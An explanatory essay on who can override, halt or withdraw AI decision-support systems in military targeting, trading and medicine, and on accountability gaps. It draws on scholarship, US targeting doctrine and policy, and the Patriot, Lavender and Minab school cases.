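# Who can stop an AI system that informs military, financial or medical decisions, and who answers when nobody does

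## What it means to stop an AI system, and when no one is accountable

Armed forces, trading firms and hospitals now rely on software for decisions that can kill people or lose large sums of money. Some of this software, usually called decision-support systems, only makes recommendations. For example, a targeting program proposes a building to strike, or a hospital program scores a patient for urgency, and a person formally decides. Other software, such as a trading algorithm that sends orders to a market, acts without a person approving each step. Somebody should be able to stop either kind when it goes wrong.

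That arrangement can fail before the harm, when the person with the power to stop the system does not use it or cannot use it in practice. It can also fail afterwards, when no one can make any person or body explain what happened and bear the consequences, which is an accountability gap. The two failures often occur together, but they are separate. A hospital may be held responsible for a mistake that nobody on its staff could have prevented, while a doctor who could easily have prevented a mistake may never be asked about it.

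### Accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or even a journalist. Bovens had European Union officials in mind, but the definition is not limited to them.

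The definition is deliberately narrow. Publishing records does not meet it, because no particular body has to examine them. A voluntary statement does not meet it either, because the person making it was free to stay silent. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition, but Bovens includes them because he thinks the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely providing information. The sanction can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and it need not be imposed. A court that hears the evidence and clears everyone has still held them to account, so a lack of punishment does not by itself show an accountability gap.

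Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, whereas stopping a system is a form of control used before or during the harm. The two influence each other mainly because people who expect to answer for their conduct tend to adjust it in advance.

### Override, halt and withdrawal

A stop is any act that keeps an AI output from taking effect. An override rejects or changes one output while the system keeps running. A halt temporarily suspends the whole system. In a withdrawal, the user, the supplier or a regulator takes the system out of use.

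| | War | Trading | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | An officer rejects one recommended target | A trader cancels one order that an algorithm has placed | A nurse ranks a patient as more urgent than the score suggests |
| Halt | A commander suspends the targeting software after a misidentification | A firm cancels all of an algorithm's open orders and blocks new ones | A hospital switches off an alert while staff check its accuracy |
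| Withdrawal | A defence ministry retires the software | The firm retires the algorithm | A regulator orders the product off the market |

These powers usually belong to different people, who see different things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In its hospital examples, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient in real time but cannot see "drift", the decline in a model's performance over time, from a single scan. A system designer, who never meets the patient, watches many cases for drift and retrains the model. A compliance officer uses patient reports to insist on retraining. If clinicians override the same error every week and nobody with the power to halt the system hears about it, the system will keep making the error, and the next clinician may miss it.

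### What a working stop needs

To stop an AI system, a person needs five things. They need authority, meaning that the organisation accepts their decision and the system carries it out. They need information about the case and the system's weaknesses, and enough time to use it. They need a ground, meaning a reason that entitles or obliges them to act, such as a breached limit or a legal duty. Finally, they need protection from punishment for acting on that ground.

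This list overlaps with a better-known one. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combined work from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, and concluded that an overseer is effective if and only if they have:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help
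- self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk

Authority is roughly causal power, and information is roughly epistemic access. Both depend on time. An overseer with a few seconds to react may not understand a warning, and one whose override button works only for a split second may not press it in time. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, as when a stop button is broken or a workplace ignores the overseer's actions by default.

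The lists differ most on grounds and protection. Sterz and colleagues don't treat either as a separate condition, but both affect the conditions they do list. An overseer needs some normative knowledge to judge which intervention is best, and a clear ground supplies part of it. On protection, they suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they could justify rejecting it. The five conditions, in turn, leave out self-control, so a severely sleep-deprived overseer could have all five and still fail. The lists differ because the five conditions are mostly things an organisation provides, while the 2024 list describes the state of a person.

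That list also links stopping a system to blame, because on this account causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. An organisation that withholds power or knowledge from its overseer therefore loses both its safeguard and the person it could fairly have blamed.

### An emergency-room case

An invented case, loosely based on a diagnostic example in Gaube and colleagues, shows how a doctor can override an AI system. At two in the morning, a 70-year-old man has a head scan after a fall. Software estimates the probability of bleeding in each scan and orders the radiologist's queue by it. It scores this scan low, so the man faces a wait of several hours. The emergency doctor notices that he takes blood thinners and is growing drowsy. She overrides the software by moving his scan to the top of the queue, the radiologist finds a bleed, and the man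 goes to surgery.

Suppose instead that the doctor has no authority to reorder the queue. Only the radiology department can do that, and the "request review" button on her screen sends a message that nobody reads at night. She knows about the problem but can't fix it, and the radiologist who could fix it doesn't know. The person to question is whoever left the inbox unattended, though quite possibly nobody ever decided to leave it that way.

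Suppose instead that the doctor doesn't know the software misses thin bleeds in older patients. The supplier found this in its tests and warned the hospital, but the warning never got past the purchasing office. The man is not drowsy yet, and she has no reason to doubt a low score. The supplier can point to its warning, the purchasing office can say that it makes no clinical decisions, and the doctor did nothing wrong.

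When reviewers lack time, the gap in accountability is harder to see because the records name someone who approved the decision. The doctor has to confirm the order of thirty scans between patients, so she clicks through them in a minute, and the log shows that she approved the queue. Gaube and colleagues warn about this kind of oversight, which gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it. An inquiry that relies on the log will blame her and overlook the manager who set the workload.

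In the case with no stated ground for overriding the score, the doctor is uneasy about it but leaves it alone, because hospital policy does not say when she may or must depart from it. A review panel can question her later, but the hospital has given it no standard for judging her decision. Negligence law may supply one, but only through a lawsuit.

In the case without protection, she knows enough and could act, but her manager treats overrides as delays, and a colleague lost shifts after making several. She leaves the scan where it is. By the reasoning of Sterz and colleagues, she is morally responsible because she had the power, the knowledge and the self-control. She therefore answers for the harm, while the manager who discouraged overrides does not.

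### Where the idea of a gap comes from

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, partly because of the "problem of many hands". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the argument for machine learning. Blame normally falls on a person whose faulty action caused the harm. When many people contribute, the person closest to the harm is often not the one who made the important decision. Nissenbaum found this problem at four levels: no single person in a company makes all the development decisions, several teams write different parts of the program, the program depends on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning involves even more people, because developers often build on models that another company has already trained for general use.

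Another of Nissenbaum's barriers is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, an excuse that machine learning has arguably made more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe any missed cancer as one of the errors they predicted.

Accountability is still possible. Bovens, who discusses many hands in government, says a forum can pursue the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member of the group, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. He considers the last approach the fairest, while pursuing the organisation saves the forum from working out who did what. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms through a chain of developers as a technical challenge that people can meet.

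*The responsibility gap* (2004), by the philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias, makes the stronger claim that when machines keep learning, there are cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Matthias holds that responsibility requires control. In his account, a manufacturer hands over control of an ordinary machine through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. If the machine follows the manual, the operator answers for the results, and if it does not, the manufacturer does. This division fails for a machine that keeps learning, because its behaviour comes to depend on experience that neither of them supplied. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns to judge terrain from its own video images and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to do so, and the programmer can say that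 the algorithm was suitable and correctly written.

Matthias considers whether a human checker could solve this problem for software that diagnoses lung cancer. He rejects the idea because the software is meant for places that have no expert available. That objection does not apply to most decision-support systems, which are designed to be used by an expert. His argument is also strongest for systems that continue to learn after release.

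Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Blaming the programmers is unfair if they were not negligent, since part of being autonomous is making choices that the programmers did not predict. Blaming the commanding officer becomes less fair the more the machine chooses its own targets. Blaming the machine makes little sense if nobody can punish it. But Sparrow argues that a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, as a minimal form of respect for the enemy, and that it is therefore unethical to use a weapon that typically makes this impossible.

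Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, though he expects the speed of combat to push humans out of these decisions. He also sees a version of the problem in decision support. If a fighter pilot fires because a computer has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame. This part of his argument bears most directly on current targeting software, and it does not require any machine to be autonomous in a deep sense.

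In reply, several writers accept that someone must answer and try to identify that person. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command, which already spreads responsibility across ranks. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a sufficiently senior person could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Goetze (2022) grants that perhaps no human is blameworthy, but argues that computing professionals still have a duty to take responsibility for the harm. A blank check would give a forum someone to question. It is less clear whether it would be fair to punish that person for something they could not foresee, which was Sparrow's original worry.

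In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned the problem into a requirement for designers. Like Matthias, they draw on philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of control. Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. Their "tracing" condition requires that its outcomes always lead back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. In the emergency room, tracking fails if doctors care whether a patient takes blood thinners but the software gives this no weight. Tracing fails if nobody, from the developer to the doctor, was in a position to understand and control the queue. A system could satisfy both conditions through good decisions made months earlier, because neither requires a person to be able to stop it at every moment.

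### Whether the technology creates the gap

Other writers deny that the technology creates any gap. The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that moral responsibility is a practice flexible enough to cover new technologies. Lukas Filler, in the 2026 chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, attributes any gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and sees the main danger as commanders using a machine's output as a moral excuse. Filler compares the commander to a navy captain who loses command after a negligent collision with another ship, even if asleep at the time, because responsibility comes with authority.

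Because AI systems can be unpredictable, Filler argues that nobody should field one whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they will use it. If someone does, the fault lies in the decision to deploy. Filler also doubts the value of last-second overrides, and places real control earlier, in testing, legal review and limits on use. If that is right, the power to halt or withdraw a system matters more than the power to reject one output. Detailed logs can show how a system reached an output, but a person or body still has to call someone to account for it.

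This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could fairly be held accountable, but it does much less to show whether anybody is in practice. The captain loses the command because a navy has inquiries, and superiors who act on them. Matthias seems to have moved some way towards the institutional view. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

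Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "responsibility" for several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, which *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) lists as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A public body may still owe an explanation for an accident even if nobody is culpable for it.

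A real case would support the view that the gap is inherent only if competent people could not have foreseen the harm, developers tested properly, the deployer passed on the warnings, and the person in charge had a real chance to intervene. It would support the view that institutions are to blame if a person or body knew of the danger, or should have known, and had the power to act. That second view would also gain support if two organisations used the same software and only one could say who was answerable.

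In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, than participants who had one. This fits the theory that responsibility depends on knowledge and control. But an institutionalist could cite the same result, because the experimenters had taken the choice away, much as an employer might. Experiments on how overseers feel therefore cannot settle whether the responsibility gap is inherent or created by institutions. For decision support in particular, the burden of proof seems to fall on those who think the gap is inherent, because a person is already present and an organisation can usually give that person the authority, information, time, grounds and protection they need.

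## Who can cancel a strike that software has recommended

In the US armed forces, several people handle a target between the software's recommendation and the strike. All of them can object, but only some can cancel the strike on their own authority.

They follow a six-phase procedure called the joint targeting cycle, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon has since revised this manual, but the 2018 edition is the latest public one. The phases often overlap, and a headquarters may have many targets at different points in the cycle.

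The best-known decision-support system in this process is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to sort drone footage by computer. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it now collates data from many sources and recommends possible combat moves. Anthropic's language model Claude was added to Maven in late 2024, and commanders could use the two together to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations. By March 2026, every combatant command (a headquarters that runs US operations in a region) was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

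### From recommendation to strike

Suppose that Maven flags a warehouse in a port as a likely missile store.

Some limits on what happens next come from the first phase, when the commander sets objectives and gives guidance on targets. At that point nobody has proposed the warehouse as a target, and software can do little more than supply background analysis. But the commander can rule out whole categories of target in advance, and the staff keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals. If the warehouse is on the list, the recommendation should go no further. This safeguard doesn't require anyone to react quickly, as long as the list is right.

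Maven probably matters most in the second phase, target development and prioritisation. It can compare images and reports, flag the warehouse and rank it against other candidates. Analysts then collect the evidence in an electronic target folder, and intelligence agencies vet it, as Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes. An analyst can decline to put the warehouse forward, the agencies can refuse to support it, and a targeting officer can take it off the list. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, notes that doctrine requires targeting officers to review current intelligence from all sources rather than simply accept a building's label in a database.

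In the third phase, capabilities analysis, planners match the target to a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Software can suggest the weapon and help with the estimate. The planners mostly advise, for example by reporting that no available bomb would destroy the warehouse without also hitting the flats next door. If the estimated harm to civilians is high, the decision usually goes to a more senior commander, who can refuse the strike.

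The fourth phase is the commander's decision and the assignment of forces. Software can rank the options, but the commander can reject the warehouse as a target for any reason, including a vague sense that something is wrong. A military lawyer, called a judge advocate in the US, advises on whether the strike would be lawful.

In the fifth phase, a unit plans the mission and carries it out. For targets that appear at short notice, the staff work through a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Software can help with the search and update the target's position. The weapon operator and the commander can still hold fire, as long as the weapon allows it. A pilot who sees families sheltering at the warehouse can turn away, but a crew launching a cruise missile from a ship far out at sea may see only coordinates.

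*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026) describes a case that shows what a person on the spot can notice. A congressional commission used the case to open a hearing. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, the US squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A planner with only a video feed could easily have mistaken them for attackers.

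By the sixth phase, combat assessment, the warehouse has already been hit, but a second strike on it can still be cancelled. Staff judge what the weapon hit and whether to attack again, and software can compare images from before and after. If Maven was wrong, someone should discover the error in this phase and warn other users. At the same hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked to what extent the Pentagon was checking target accuracy across thousands of strikes. The Pentagon's inspector general had reported in May 2026 that funding for a civilian-harm data platform had ended.

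### Who has a veto

| Person | Power over a recommended target | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Can decline to nominate it | Someone else can nominate it |
| Targeting officer | Can remove it from the list | A superior can restore it |
| Military lawyer | Advises that a strike would be unlawful | The commander makes the decision |
| Commander | Can reject it, or call off the attack | Relies on evidence that others gathered |
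| Weapon operator | Can hold fire or abort | Often cannot see the target |

The analyst and the targeting officer can cancel a strike only if nobody senior disagrees. The lawyer has no formal veto, but legal advice can be more effective in practice than the analyst's veto, because a commander who orders a strike after hearing that it is illegal will have little excuse later. However, the lawyer usually reads the same folder as everyone else. Just Security concludes that a legal review based on an outdated classification would not have revealed the error at Minab.

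The commander has the broadest power to cancel a strike but, on a busy day, perhaps the least time to consider each target. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, though people may have had longer to decide on each, since staff work in parallel and had presumably prepared many of the targets long before. Somebody still had to check many target folders, whether in advance or on the day. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

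Each entry in the table is an override, which stops a single attack. The targeting cycle defines much less clearly who can halt the software itself. A commander could presumably order the staff to stop using Maven after several bad recommendations. An analyst who noticed the pattern first would have to persuade the commander to give that order during a campaign that relied on Maven for speed.

### The legal grounds for stopping

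In some circumstances, the law requires people to stop an attack, as well as permitting them to. The main source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The US has not joined it, but Just Security treats the provisions on verification and military targets as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

Article 57(2) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. It also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

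Planners and decision-makers have the duty to verify, but the clause on cancelling doesn't specify who must act, so the natural reading is that it also covers the crew. The commander's approval doesn't end anyone's obligations, because Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation. If a drone operator sees children walking into the warehouse ten minutes after the commander approved the strike, the operator can't rely on that approval alone to justify going ahead.

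The duty to cancel a strike is weak because it applies only when a reason to cancel becomes apparent to someone, which won't happen if no one looks at the warehouse again. Most of the protection therefore comes from the duty to verify the target, and how much that duty requires depends on what counts as "feasible".

Feasible precautions vary with the time and resources available and the conditions of the operation. Soldiers under fire can check less than a staff planning a strike for next week. Just Security argues that the standard requires at least reasonably current data, and that using years-old data is hard to defend when the target is a fixed building that anyone can inspect in commercial satellite images.

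Faster software could loosen or tighten this standard. A commander might argue that the pace of operations left no time to check. That argument is weak if the commander chose the pace and the target was a building, which could not move. The same software makes more checks feasible. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing every proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Once such a check takes seconds, skipping it is hard to justify.

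Article 52(3) also requires an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a school, is contributing to military action to presume that it is not. Software can express this doubt as a number, but the Protocol sets no threshold. If a system puts the chance that a school is being used as a command post at 94%, it is unclear whether the remaining 6% counts as doubt. The presumption also can't help if a database lists the school as a barracks, because its users then have no reason for doubt.

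The US holds that an attack meets the obligation in these rules if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believes the target is lawful, because commanders can act only on the information they have. Just Security contrasts this with an objective reading, under which a strike aimed at a building that is in fact civilian breaks the law even if the attacker made an honest mistake. It adds that a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful, although it may reduce the attacker's blame.

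Under the US reading, a commander who relied on software must have been reasonable in trusting that output about that kind of target. A commander who knew how the system had performed in tests, and that an analyst had checked a recent image, would have a good case, much stronger than that of one who knew only that the system was usually right. Criminal liability is a separate question with a higher threshold.

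### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Most of the specific rules on military AI concern autonomous weapons rather than decision-support systems like Maven. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compared the two kinds of system for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It need not use AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Its role is confined to carrying out the mission, whereas decision-support systems work across several phases of targeting and can describe a situation, forecast what an enemy will do or recommend an action.

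An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus as a tank can attack it at once. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, there is no attack until a person acts on it. That person is a safeguard the autonomous weapon lacks, but only if they check the recommendation. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias can lead that person to passively approve what the system recommends. They say the legal concern with autonomous weapons is whether users can foresee and control the effects, while with decision support it is whether people rely too heavily on a machine when they make legal assessments.

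A targeting system whose users approve every recommendation behaves much like an autonomous weapon. A weapon able to act alone can also be kept under human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack.

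### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

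The directive does not define "appropriate". The US told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the setting. This flexibility is reasonable up to a point, since a ship defending itself against a salvo of missiles can't wait for a person to consider each one. But the vagueness leaves an operator without a clear test of when there has been too little judgement.

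The more concrete requirements are about stopping a weapon. If it cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or prompt an operator for more input. Trained operators must have clear feedback on what the weapon is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must test these weapons under realistic conditions.

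Most new US autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before use. Each time, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree, so any one of them can block the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems supervised by operators are exempt. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

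The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, although officials have often described it that way. In a June 2026 NOTUS article, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that a human operator had always been "in the loop" under the directive. An army colonel had made a similar claim about the 2012 version. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said he was wrong. The 2023 text supports the think tank's reading, because it defines weapons that need no further human input and gives officials a procedure for approving them.

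Maven falls mostly outside these rules because the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and Maven displays a map and ranks targets but does not fire anything. A missile that later hits one of those targets may well be covered. But if an officer picked the target from Maven's list, the missile is only semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the target. The definition doesn't depend on how long the officer spent studying the evidence.

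The directive draws on AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 for its AI capabilities in general. One of them, which covers Maven, requires engineers to make it possible to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. It does not specify who should deactivate the system, or after how many errors.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition to treat the software-driven "kill chain", the whole sequence from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system in its own right. Targeting software could then face the same reviews as a missile. But suppliers change software far more often than missiles, and the directive already requires a new senior review when an autonomous weapon's algorithms change substantially. Requiring such a review for every significant update of Maven could delay corrections as well as new features. A narrower rule might require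 a new review only for changes to how the software identifies or ranks targets.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Commanders remain accountable for meeting legal obligations. At the same time, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

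A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, was less concerned about a revision. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but that it would be useful for Congress to put the human role into law.

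The deadline was 3 September. On 16 September Military Times was still citing the 2023 directive, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a replacement since. The memorandum also ordered a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems, and a classified annex, both within 90 days. That policy could matter more for Maven than the directive does, because it is not limited to weapons.

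NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, reported that Pentagon officials had approved a revised targeting manual in April. The manual is not classified, but the Pentagon has not published it. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

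When a human has to initiate a strike, it doesn't happen if the officer responsible is unsure, distracted or asleep. If an AI initiates strikes and the officer monitors them, the strike goes ahead in all of those cases. The officer's formal authority could be the same under both arrangements, but to stop a strike the AI has initiated, they need enough information and time to intervene before the weapon hits.

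The chapter describes a possible future, and the rest of the manual is more cautious. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. In response to Bloomberg, a Pentagon official said that the Pentagon's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

### Australia and the United Kingdom

Article 57 binds Australia and the UK by treaty because both have joined Additional Protocol I. Their policies on human control are worded differently from the American one. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, compares them. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and a broader Ministry of Defence document refers to meaningful human control, achieved through human involvement that suits the context. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 requires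 AI use to be lawful and controls to be proportionate. However, no published Australian doctrine explains what standard a commander must meet when a target comes from AI.

The article illustrates the problem with an officer who has ninety seconds to decide on a recommendation and a lawyer who has thirty seconds to advise. An ally's software produced the recommendation, with a confidence score of 0.94, and an ally's intelligence staff compiled the supporting evidence. The officer asks whether to apply the ally's standard or their own, and has to improvise a way of checking. In practice, according to The Cove, Australian commanders in a coalition work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool.

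It proposes several procedures that units could try before the doctrine is in place. A second person would have to authorise riskier strikes, and so could veto them. Staff would also flag recommendations that rest on doubtful data or a recently updated model, though a flag would change only the paperwork and the later review and would not stop the strike. The lawyer would ask five questions, the first being whether evidence independent of the AI can distinguish the target as lawful, and the last being what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.

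## Three military failures: Patriot, Lavender and the Minab school

### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies objects in the sky. It can fire at incoming missiles automatically or on its crew's command. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people on board.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the battery's crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was coming for them, and fired. The battery had no direct link to its headquarters, which might have recognised the aircraft. The crew had the authority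 to hold fire but lacked the information and time to realise they should.

On 2 April the software tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a further order and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Leaving the launchers on standby was the crew's last chance to prevent the launch, but they seem not to have realised this.

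The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It concluded that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but the batteries in Iraq engaged only nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board also criticised the identification equipment and the weak links between radars. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

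The inquiries concentrated on equipment and procedures, and no member of a Patriot crew appears to have faced prosecution.

### Lavender, Gaza

Almost everything known about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. The magazines +972 and Local Call published his investigation in April 2024. The officers described a machine-learning system that scored nearly every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Engineers had trained it on data about known militants. Signs that raised a person's score reportedly included sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant and changing phones often.

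Commanders set the score above which a person became a target, and lowering it lengthened the list. At its peak the list reportedly had 37,000 names. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

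One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. A separate program signalled when the target had gone home, and aircraft often bombed him there, with his family. The officers said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant.

The 20-second check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civil-defence worker whose phone habits resembled a militant's, or a man who had inherited a militant's old phone. If the sample was representative, roughly 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, and the check would have caught almost none of those errors. The reviewing officers had formal authority to reject a name, but too little time and information. They also had no useful grounds for rejecting one, because the only test they reportedly had to apply was the target's sex.

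By this account, the commanders who saw the sample's results were best placed to stop the system. They had time and knew the approximate error rate. They could have kept the full review for every name or raised the threshold, but they approved the system instead.

The Israeli military denies most of this. It told The Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The Guardian also found a video of a 2023 talk in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group from known ones. The talk casts doubt on the claim that the military does not use AI to identify militants, but it doesn't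 confirm the reported 20-second reviews or 10% error rate.

Later reporting has supported some of the surrounding details. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In autumn 2024, a United Nations special committee criticised Israel's AI-assisted targeting for its minimal human oversight. Israel does not appear to have published any inquiry into Lavender, and no officer appears to have faced charges over its use.

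### How the Minab school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day there, and AP reported that teachers had been asking parents by phone to collect their children. The missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

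The missiles probably hit the building they were aimed at. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to TimesLIVE's *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the compound were the only places struck within five kilometres over three days. The school building had once belonged to the compound, and American planners thought it still did.

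The Pentagon has not published its findings. Anyone can examine the satellite images, videos and web pages that provide evidence about the school itself. Evidence about what happened inside the US military comes almost entirely from anonymous officials. Some of Bloomberg's sources took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation, but outsiders cannot check their account against the documents.

By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business directory. The US military's main target database still recorded the site as an IRGC facility.

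In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the main database, and the note never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which is also based on Bloomberg's reporting. The New York Times had reported that the analyst told one other person. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years without correcting the entry.

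The analyst apparently had no effective way to change the record, and the people who could change it did not have the analyst's information, as with the unread inbox in the emergency-room case. The strike was almost seven years away, so there was time to correct the record. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, later wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what formal procedure an analyst can use to report such a concern, and what review follows.

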